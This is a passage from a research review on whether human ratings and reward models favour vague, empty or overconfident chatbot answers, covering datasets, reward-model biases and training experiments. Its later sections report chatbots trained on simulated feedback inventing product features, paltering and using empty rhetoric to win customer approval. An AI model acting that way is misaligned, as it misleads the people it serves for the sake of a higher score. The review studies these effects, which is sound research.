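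The repair targeted unsafe content, and nobody seems to have tried it on empty responses, where it would probably be harder. In the refusal pairs, nearly every voter had made the choice the team wanted to undo. The preference for emotional support in PRISM is much weaker. The supportive response would win about 535 of 1,000 such pairs. Swapping all the labels would reduce that to 465, which would reverse the slight preference but would also corrupt hundreds of labels where the rater had rightly chosen the advice.

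A developer would have to swap the chosen and rejected responses only in pairs where the emptier response won, except where the user wanted comfort. That requires reading the prompts or using a language model that can classify them reliably. Testing the result would require a benchmark that measures informativeness, since a safety score wouldn't show the difference.

### Validation and indirect advice

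Other researchers have started from features they already suspected. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants others to respect. Two of the behaviours it measures, validation and indirectness (making suggestions instead of telling the user what to do), resemble forms of emptiness.

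They had GPT-4o mark whether each behaviour was present, then compared the preferred and dispreferred responses in two collections. The first contained about 1,400 requests for personal advice from PRISM and two other datasets. The second was a sample of 10,000 pairs from Helpful and Harmless, split evenly between its two parts.

| Data | Validation: chosen | Validation: rejected | Indirectness: chosen | Indirectness: rejected |
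|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 38% | 33% | 58% | 54% |
| Harmless half | 6% | 4% | 49% | 31% |
| Helpful half | 4% | 4% | 45% | 51% |

For advice requests, both behaviours were significantly more common in the preferred responses, though the gap in validation is small. If one response's validation were unrelated to the other's, the validating response would be preferred in about 55% of the pairs in which only one validated the user. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because two responses to the same prompt probably resemble each other. Even so, it is close to the 53% or 54% for emotional support implied by Movva and colleagues' figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were separate, because about two thirds of the advice requests came from PRISM, where Movva and colleagues found their effect.

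When the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's data are combined, indirectness was more common in the chosen responses (47%) than in the rejected ones (41%). That difference comes entirely from the harmless half, where raters compared responses to red-team prompts and, as the hand audit found, many chosen responses were unhelpful. In the helpful half, indirectness was more common in the rejected responses.

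Indirectness is also a poor measure of emptiness. GPT-4o is instructed to label "Here are some steps you can consider" as indirect and "Here's a step-by-step approach to resolve this issue" as direct, regardless of what the steps are. A detailed plan that opens politely would be labeled indirect, while empty advice like "You must find the right balance" would probably be labeled direct. A preference for indirect responses is therefore mostly a preference for suggestions over commands.

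The validation score has a similar problem. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test of sycophancy, criticises it for flagging any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that introduces a correct and independent reply. Both "How frustrating, it's probably overwatering" and "How frustrating" alone would count as validating. The labels are fairly consistent, though. Three trained annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.70, and GPT-4o matched their majority label in 83% to 88% of cases.

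Cheng and colleagues compared simple averages without controlling for length. Longer responses have more room for both sympathy and suggestions, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for length. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on correlations in the chatbot experiments described earlier, but those experiments tested agreement with the user rather than informativeness.

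Cheng and colleagues suggest that trained models may learn preferences like these. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy preceded preference training. One of the families was Tülu 3, whose preference data is among the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. Tülu 3's average score on the ELEPHANT measures was 74.5% before preference training and 73.7% after. That fits the feature analysis, in which the Tülu data showed a large preference for direct, substantive answers and no feature for emotional support. Across all the models and tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of about 4 percentage points.

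### Style and tone on Chatbot Arena

Companies use Chatbot Arena's rankings to advertise their models, which gave the site's operators a practical reason to study style. In August 2024 they added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula that produces the rankings, so that a model wouldn't gain from long or heavily formatted replies alone. Length had by far the largest effect of these features. They later made a similar adjustment for emotional tone and emoji.

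These adjustments help readers of the leaderboard, but they don't alter the votes. A reward model trained on the raw data still learns the preference for length and formatting. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 points even with length held constant. The adjustments also don't measure informativeness, so a concrete answer and a vague one with the same length, layout and tone would be adjusted identically.

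The best-known dispute about style on the site concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 an experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place, but the publicly released version later ranked far lower. The experimental version wrote long, enthusiastic replies full of emoji, and many people concluded that its charm had swayed voters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring personality traits in models and in rating data, compares the two versions in detail.

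The episode shows that a company can tune a model to win votes, but it is weak evidence that voters like empty answers. The two versions differed in length, tone, layout and content, so we can't tell from their rankings which difference mattered. Safety may also have played a part. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with 1,000 refusal labels swapped, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Sixteen of the 30 models they examined moved by at least 50 rating points, so a ranking can depend a good deal on a voter preference unrelated to how informative the answers are.

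### Penalties for admitting uncertainty

Earlier regressions found some of the same patterns. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label features of responses in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's stated views. Yang and colleagues summarise the wider finding as showing that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. This result concerns responses that validate the user, not responses that lack content.

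*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied votes from real conversations with chatbots and found that people were not very sensitive to errors, liked responses that supported their own position and clearly disliked a model admitting its limits. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar insensitivity to errors in their raters. The dislike of admitted limits fits the large penalties for refusal and cautious framing on Chatbot Arena.

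*Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), found that raters in preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues see their results for Helpful and Harmless as support for the related finding that training on this data makes models overconfident. The 14-point penalty they found is for a single feature that covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting. Some of those responses dodged a question the model could have answered, and others honestly reported that it didn't know. A reward model that learns to penalise both would discourage evasion, but it would also push a language model to sound certain when it has no grounds to be.

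PRISM's raters preferred more balanced responses. They marked down responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10 points) and those that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14), but also definitive opinions (−8). On Reddit, a definitive answer gained 8 points. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. One rater there said they chose a response because its rival was too strict about the language level a job required. The qualified answer they chose was also more informative, because it explained which jobs required which level.

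## How reward models amplify a taste for vagueness

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so its preferences can differ from those of the people who labelled its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this difference for five features of chatbot answers, including vagueness, where an answer mentions many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. Four reward models scored the vaguer of two answers higher in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. The models did differ from people on those test questions, but the cause is less clear than the paper suggests, partly because most of the training labels did not come from people.

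### Rewriting an answer and rewriting it back

Testing whether a reward model favors vagueness itself requires pairs of answers that differ in little else. To produce them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o first answer a question normally, then rewrite the answer as a broad overview that "sounds comprehensive" but gives little detail about anything. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote the overview to be precise, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The test compares only the overview and this final version.

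This procedure comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which noted that a language model asked to change one thing also changes others. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos. Suppose vagueness lowers an answer's score by 0.3 points and tidier writing raises it by 0.5. If GPT-4o makes a precise answer vague and also tidies it, the score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, and vagueness appears to help. When GPT-4o then makes the vague answer precise again, the text stays tidy and scores 1.5. Comparing 1.2 with 1.5 gives the correct effect, −0.3, because both texts have been tidied.

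The side effects cancel only if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and the value of those changes is independent of the feature under study. Vagueness may not meet the first condition. The one vague answer that Bharadwaj and colleagues print has eight headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while its precise counterpart is in ordinary paragraphs. Reward models give higher scores to lists and headings, so layout could account for some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

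### How often the models chose the vague version

The paper uses two measures:

skew = pairs in which the model scores the flawed version higher / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

The ideal skew equals the rate at which people choose the flawed version, since they may have good reasons to like a list or a longer answer. The ideal miscalibration is zero. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of 50% regardless of what people preferred, so 50% is a useful benchmark.

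For the vagueness test, the team used 78 research questions that people had written for an earlier dataset and generated 22 similar ones. With 100 questions, a skew of 61% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 71%, so the models' preference for vague answers could be quite weak. The miscalibration above 50% is more striking, because it means that random guessing would have matched the human judgments on these pairs at least as well as the reward models did.

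Three commercial models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers more often than people did. Their instructions were only to pick the better response and did not mention detail or depth. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

The gap between the reward models and people varied across the other features. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

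Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so people's choices went slightly against these features, while the models' choices favored them more strongly. Squaring these averages shows that the average feature accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's choices and 13% in the models'.

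### Who judged the answers

The team recruited online raters for four of the features, but three of the authors judged the vagueness answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could easily recognise an answer made of sweeping generalities as the deliberately vague one, so their votes aren't conclusive evidence of what an ordinary user would prefer.

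The authors were at least fairly consistent with one another. The paper reports an agreement rate of 85.7%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so they were unanimous on about 57% of the questions. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time and reach an agreement rate of 75%. The online raters fell below that for both length (71.9%) and sycophancy (74.1%), so their majority verdicts on those features are an unreliable standard for any model.

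The questions were mostly about research on language processing. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions because these call for detailed answers, so a preference for vague ones would be a clear fault. But the question behind the printed example is about how researchers have studied a certain topic, and a newcomer might reasonably want a broad survey. The precise answer also isn't very precise, since it names two families of language models and then praises their "remarkable ability" to understand context.

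The test also did not establish that the precise answers were correct. GPT-4o supplied the details, and the researchers report no fact-check. If a detail was invented, scoring a vague answer above it would have been reasonable, although the researchers, as specialists, would probably have noticed the worst inventions.

These objections limit how far the result extends, but they don't invalidate it. The reward models scored the same pairs that the authors examined, and they predicted which answer specialists would find more useful no better than chance. Even if headings caused the errors, a vague answer with headings would still score too high.

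### Where the training labels came from

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs to see whether the labels already contained the same preferences. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They report no comparable advantage for vague responses. Vagueness was related to the labels in much the same way as it was to the human verdicts on the rewritten pairs.

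Most of these labels were not human preferences, although the paper describes them that way. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the collection's 81,973 pairs. One is a set of counterexamples that Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built in *OffsetBias* to stop LLM judges from choosing impressive but faulty answers.

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
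|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from an earlier reward model, ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule: refusals win on harmful prompts and lose on harmless ones |

So people compared the quality of responses in about 9% of the pairs. The list also attributes the WildGuardMix labels to people, but those labels only record whether a prompt was harmful and whether the response refused. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, which may differ slightly, but not enough for most of its labels to come from people.

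The 65.5% and 54.4% figures mostly reflect ArmoRM's choices. For each Magpie prompt, a language model wrote five responses, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses. This matters especially for interpreting the jargon result. The new reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of test pairs, which isn't far from the 54.4% rate in their training data. They disagreed with the online raters, but those raters hadn't supplied the labels. This looks more like the models faithfully learning ArmoRM's preferences than amplifying a taste for jargon.

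The labels favoring structured responses may not show a preference for layout itself. In a separate test in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), ArmoRM ranked a response with a list above the same response without one in 50.5% of cases, no better than chance. It favored bold text 98% of the time. Structured responses in the Skywork data may therefore have won because they were better in other ways or because they also contained bold text. A reward model trained on those labels could easily have learned to reward lists instead.

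### How a model can favour what its labels did not

The same kind of mistake could produce a taste for vagueness, because labels alone don't determine which features deserve credit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different scoring functions can explain the same preferences, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity.

A reward model can learn to favour vague responses even if no training label favours them. Suppose that in the training pairs, responses that cover more aspects of a topic also explain them in more depth. A model that gives 0.8 points for each unit of breadth and 0.2 for each unit of depth will then predict the labels exactly as well as one that gives 0.2 for breadth and 0.8 for depth. But if a vague rewrite has one more unit of breadth and one less of depth than the precise version, the first model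 scores it 0.6 points higher, for a predicted win rate of 65%, while the second scores it 0.6 points lower, for a predicted win rate of 35%.

This is only an illustration, but the Skywork data could easily allow such confusion. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems and another 14% involve coding, while less than 8% are requests for advice. Few pairs can have compared a broad answer to an open question with a deep one. From this data, the models probably learned much about correct solutions and very little about the difference between an overview and an explanation.

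A slight preference in the labels can also produce much more consistent behaviour in the reward model. If jargon wins 54.4% of otherwise equal comparisons, it earns a bonus of only about 0.18 points. A reward model with that bonus represents the raters accurately, yet it will score the jargon-filled version higher in every otherwise identical pair, for a skew of 100%. Skew measures how often jargon wins, not by how much, so it can exaggerate the difference between a model and its raters.

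But a tiny bonus can matter once a language model trains against the score. In theory, the best solution to the training objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β). With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 makes the favoured response about six times as likely, relative to an equally good rival, as it was before. (Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum.)

### Few pairs are needed

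Zhang and colleagues measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model's formatting preferences. They started with a public dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair that contained the format they were studying, either lists or bold text. Then they added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in that the chosen one had the format. After training, they tested the reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

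| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before any were removed, so 0.14% is at most 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most 500. For lists, the smallest share produced most of the increase in win rate. Doubling the largest share, from 0.70% to 1.4%, raised the win rate by only two more points.

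The experiment made a bias easy to create, because the added labels always favoured the format and the researchers had removed examples that might have contradicted them. Formatting is also easier for a model to recognise than vagueness, since a few characters mark a list or bold text, while vagueness depends on what a sentence fails to explain. A hundred pairs in which a vague answer happened to win might have no visible effect in a dataset with thousands of pairs in which the more specific answer won.

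The experiment shows that the average preference in a dataset can be a poor guide to what a reward model learns. If vague answers are rare in the data but usually win where they appear, for instance because a harmlessness rule favoured them, a few hundred pairs could be enough to shape how the model scores them. Those pairs would hardly change the dataset's overall preference for concrete answers.

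### Counterexamples as a repair

The same sensitivity means that the reward models can be repaired with little extra training. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected response vague, and kept the chosen response as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 such pairs, and did the same for the other features, using 500 to 1,000 pairs each. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

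| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models' bias toward vagueness shrank the most on both measures. Its skew fell to around 31%, and the models agreed with the authors' verdicts far more often. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

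The length result shows why both columns matter. The repaired models chose long answers less often, which brought their overall rate closer to people's, but they were hardly better at predicting which long answers people preferred. For structure and sycophancy, miscalibration rose slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute those increases to overcorrection, since the original models had chosen structured answers no more often than people did and sycophantic ones somewhat less often.

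A single round of training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness also worked, though less well for vagueness. It reduced the vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5% and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

It is unclear how much the repaired models learned about vagueness in general. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training pairs and the test, following the same rewriting instructions, so the models may have learned to recognise its particular way of being vague. Each training pair also mixes vagueness with other flaws, because the vague answer was rewritten from a response that had already lost to the chosen one. Pairing the chosen response with a vague rewrite of itself would isolate vagueness better. Testing the models on vague answers that chatbots wrote without being told to be vague would show whether the training generalises.

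### The opposite taste

Other researchers have found that some LLM judges overrate answers with specific details. Park and colleagues call this "concreteness bias", the tendency to rate an answer higher because it cites authorities, numbers or complicated terms. They wrote test cases in which the wrong answer had more of these details, and counted how often a judge still picked the right one.

GPT-4o succeeded in 92.9% of these cases, GPT-3.5 in 60.7%, and Mixtral, an open model, in 42.9%. PandaLM, a small model built for judging, succeeded in only 14.3%. Of the four existing reward models tested, two made no mistakes and the weakest scored 57.1%. Because there were only 14 cases, each shown in both orders, these figures can separate very good judges from very bad ones but can't reliably rank judges that are closer together.

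Concreteness bias and a taste for vagueness are compatible. Park and colleagues made the detailed answer wrong, while Bharadwaj and colleagues made the vague answer broader and left open whether the details were true. A model that can't check facts may reward anything that looks thorough, such as a long list of aspects or an impressive statistic. The jargon result fits this explanation because complicated terms are among the details that trigger concreteness bias.

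Training reward models not to favor concrete detail might encourage a taste for vagueness. Park and colleagues built about a third of the OffsetBias dataset by having GPT-4 answer a slightly different question from the one asked, then pairing that answer, as the rejected response, with a correct one that usually came from a weaker model. The rejected response therefore tended to be more concrete as well as off topic. They warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend using theirs only alongside other data.

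Since those counterexamples make up a tenth of the Skywork collection, they could have contributed to the preference for vague responses that Bharadwaj and colleagues later found in models trained on it. They may not have, though, because many of the other rejected responses in OffsetBias leave out something necessary, which should train a model to penalize omissions. Retraining a reward model on Skywork without OffsetBias would answer the question, but nobody seems to have tried it.

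### Newer reward models

Reward models have since learned from far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 successor to the Skywork models, draws on 40 million preference pairs. Studies from 2026 show that newer models still have strong preferences unrelated to quality, but none of them repeats the vagueness test.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose flaws in an 8-billion-parameter model from that series and test them on rewritten responses. The most relevant flaw appeared in answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding invented details to a response raised its score by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to winning 93% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the responses in place of people, preferred the ones with invented details in only 16%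 of comparisons. This result shows concreteness bias in a leading reward model, on a much larger sample than Park and colleagues had. The same model also scored some answers higher when the rewriter put three spaces between the words, so not every such preference has a sensible explanation.

Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would discourage hedged non-answers but not confident overviews.

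*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The team collected Chatbot Arena votes in which the preferred response was at a disadvantage in style, and five reward models identified that response only 32.8% of the time on average. A score below 50% is less surprising given that the test deliberately uses pairs in which style is misleading. One of the five, a 3-billion-parameter model that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested, scored 36.2%. The team raised the average to 50.8% by editing only the final layer, which turns a model's internal representation into a score. Their edits cover features such as length, formatting, confidence and hedging, but not vagueness.

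Correcting a bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones. They instead found the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a bias and removed it. This worked for length and expressed doubt. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right. Vagueness could be just as hard to separate from something useful, since a good answer often needs some breadth.

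Correcting a bias in the reward can also cause a different fault in the language model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a length penalty. Responses shortened from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had reported enough to rule out a similar shift.

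The same doubt applies to the fix for vagueness, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the repaired reward models on pre-written pairs of responses and did not use them to train a language model. If a repaired reward model penalises generalities but scores false details as highly as true ones, inventing details may be the easiest way for a language model to raise its score.

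## Whether trained models become vaguer on hard questions

A reward model that overrates vague answers matters to users only if language models learn to write them. Experiments so far mostly show that models trained for approval tend to invent an answer when none is available, rather than give a vague one. Empty wording also becomes more common after training in some settings. Hard questions seem the most likely place for this, since a model with few facts to offer can fall back on generalities, but nobody seems to have measured whether empty wording increases more on hard questions than on easy ones.

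### What the claim predicts

Suppose researchers take a model before and after preference training, give both versions the same easy and hard questions, and fit

informativeness = a + b × difficulty + c × training + e × (difficulty × training)

Informativeness is again the count of relevant, non-trivial claims. Difficulty is 0 for an easy question and 1 for a hard one, and training is 0 before preference training and 1 after it. The average count on easy questions before training is a, the difference between hard and easy questions before training is b, and the effect of training on easy questions is c. If training makes models vaguer on hard questions in particular, e is below zero. The numbers in this table are invented.

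| Result | Claims on easy questions | Claims on hard questions | e | Change on hard questions (c + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 6 | | |
| After training: same gain everywhere | 12 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| After training: retreat on hard questions | 12 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| After training: every count up by half | 15 | 9 | −2 | +3 |

Less detail on hard questions than on easy ones is not, by itself, evidence about ratings. If training adds the same number of claims to every answer, the finished model makes four fewer claims on hard questions than on easy ones, but the gap was the same before training because the model knew less about hard topics. A negative e isn't enough either, because if training raises every count by half, e is −2 even though the model has become more informative on hard questions. The full claim requires both e and c + e to be negative, as they are when the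 model retreats.

Evaluators also need to label each answer to a hard question, using categories such as specific and right, specific and wrong, vague, or an explained refusal, because making fewer claims can be an improvement. A model that learns to reply "I don't know, because the records for that year are lost" makes fewer claims than one that guesses. A model that is sure only of the year something happened should also give only the year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) pointed out that "4 August 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers when someone asks when Barack Obama was born, and found that language models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong.

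Theory doesn't settle whether vagueness or invention should increase. In the model of a rater's choice, careful raters reward vagueness on hard questions and careless ones reward confident invention. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) expects invention, arguing that raters mark down admissions of ignorance, so training leads models to assert everything with the same confidence. In one of the essay's examples, a model with no access to shipping data tells a customer to expect a package within three to five business days. DeVilling calls this a fabrication, but it is also generic, since it would fit almost any package. Invention and vagueness can occur in the same sentence, which makes them harder to count separately.

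### Invented answers about missing facts

Liang and colleagues compared two small open models before and after training in a simulated shop. Each scenario offers a customer three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, while the chatbot has a list of the products' features. The researchers varied the cheapest product's entry for the requested feature to show that it was present, show that it was absent, or give no information, which produced 3,600 scenarios. A language model recorded what the chatbot told the customer about the feature.

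| Model | Product data on the feature | Chatbot claimed the product had it: before | After | Chatbot said it was unknown: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | Lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8b | Has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 61.7% | 10.9% |
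| Llama-2-7b | Lacks it | 18.8% | 70.9% | 39.7% | 5.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | Has it | 76.5% | 94.5% | 16.9% | 2.4% |

Training made both models less likely to say that something was unknown, whatever the data contained. Before training, they said this about 26% and 40% of the products that plainly lacked the feature, which is an evasive answer to an easy question. Training replaced most of these evasions, and many correct answers, with false claims. The models would therefore seem more informative if judged only by the number of definite claims they made.

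When a feature is unspecified, the right reply is easy to give but disappoints the customer, so a question about it isn't quite a hard one. Liang and colleagues also report that training increased false claims more when the feature was unspecified (by 64 percentage points for Llama-3-8b) than when the product lacked it (by 56 points). This is their closest result to the interaction term e, but the order reverses in relative terms, with false claims about unspecified features rising fourfold and those about missing features nearly sixfold.

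Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. To estimate what the model "believed", they asked it directly whether the product had the feature and read off the probability it gave to each answer. After training, the chatbot's claims to customers depended much less on this estimate. The association between the product data and those claims also fell, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The direct question allowed only yes or no, so it is a poor measure of the model's beliefs about features that the data leaves open.

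The feedback in this training was simulated, although the paper describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained models come from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose between two versions of the chatbot's service. It made 10,000 of these choices for training in each setting.

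The simulated customer also gave its verdict before finding out whether the product met the requirement, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for false claims. In the model of a rater's choice, this customer is a rater with almost no chance of catching an error, so invented claims are the expected result. The experiment is good evidence of what happens under such feedback, but it can't show what a model would learn from people who check the answers.

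In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome as −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. The trained model also did worse on TruthfulQA, although it had been trained only on shopping conversations.

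### Emptier wording after training

Liang and colleagues also had an LLM judge check the replies for four faults. The next table shows how much each fault increased after training, for the shop and for two sets of questions not used in training. One set covers 100 assistant roles, such as financial adviser or car salesperson, and the other covers politics. The last column gives the estimated effect of each fault on the purchase score, with the other three held constant.

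| Fault | Rise in the shop | Rise in assistant roles | Rise on political questions | Effect on purchases, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering (true but misleading statements) | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 | −0.58 → −0.53 |

Liang and colleagues report the increases with a percent sign and don't say whether they are relative. They are probably percentage points, because the charts plot shares of responses. If they were relative, unverified claims would have risen by only about half, which would be odd given that false claims about unspecified features rose fourfold.

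In one of the published examples, the customer needs a television with an OLED screen, and the data doesn't give the screen type for two of the three models. Before training, Llama-2-7b said so. After training, it said that those two "could potentially deliver" better picture quality, with deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. That reply is vague in the way the claim predicts, since it never states whether the televisions have the feature. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate empty rhetoric, so it can't show how common such replies are. The example also raises a doubt about the figures on false claims, because the language model recording the chatbot's answers had to choose between "has it", "lacks it" and "unknown or uncertain", and it could have put a hint like this under "has it". Some of the 84.5% may be suggestive wording rather than explicit false claims.

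Even after training, empty rhetoric did not measurably worsen customers' purchases. Misleading true statements did, and training nearly doubled their estimated harm, making it almost as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. Customers can still walk away if they hear only praise, but a selective truth may lead them to buy the wrong thing. The score counts only purchases, though, so it doesn't capture other harms, such as the important time someone could lose if they ask a chatbot about a symptom and get a warm generality.

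The assistant-role questions could have shown whether training increases empty rhetoric most when the model has the least information. For each role, the model sometimes receives information about a product's strengths, sometimes about its weaknesses, and sometimes none about the relevant feature. Testing this would require comparing these conditions before and after training, but the paper reports only the overall rise for this set.

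### Noncommittal answers to contested questions

Weasel words such as "many experts say" rose by about 10 points on political questions, more than any other fault, although the training had involved only shopping. This rise is suggestive, but the judge's labels are least reliable for this fault.

Weasel words are also common in commercial models' answers. When Liang and colleagues asked five models for political opinions, the share of answers with weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's share was 91% on one set of questions about conspiracy theories. The team had no versions of these models from before preference training, so it couldn't tell whether ratings were the cause. Developers may also want neutral wording on political topics regardless of what raters prefer.

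A contested question also differs from a hard one. A model may be able to describe the arguments over a tax proposal in detail and still give an answer that doesn't take a side. "Some economists expect it to raise prices" can be an accurate report of a disagreement, and it is more informative if the answer also gives the economists' reasons. Counting weasel words doesn't distinguish an answer that gives those reasons from one that only notes that opinions differ. A prompt that invites a committed answer can also produce an empty one. When the team added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers with empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%.

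### Avoidance and graded difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored about 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter string scored about 97.

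The team labelled each answer correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidance included refusals, hedges, evasive replies and output that wasn't an answer. From the earliest GPT-3 models to GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared and the share of incorrect answers rose markedly. Errors increased with question difficulty, but avoidance hardly did, apart from a few weak correlations. If these models had learned to give vaguer answers to harder questions, hedges and evasive replies should have become more common as difficulty increased.

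This is fairly strong evidence that the models of that period didn't avoid hard questions, but weaker evidence about vagueness. Most of the tasks have short answers, such as the name of a city, which leave little room for vagueness. Avoidance also declined partly because the models became more capable. Early models often continued the text in some irrelevant way, and the team counted this as avoidance because it couldn't be read as an answer.

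Ratings alone do not explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same initial training, but only one had later tuning. Only the three LLaMA-2 pairs involved human preferences. The pattern was similar in the six BLOOM pairs, where developers had tuned the model on a mixture of tasks without any ratings. Learning to follow instructions may be enough to make a model answer when it should hold back.

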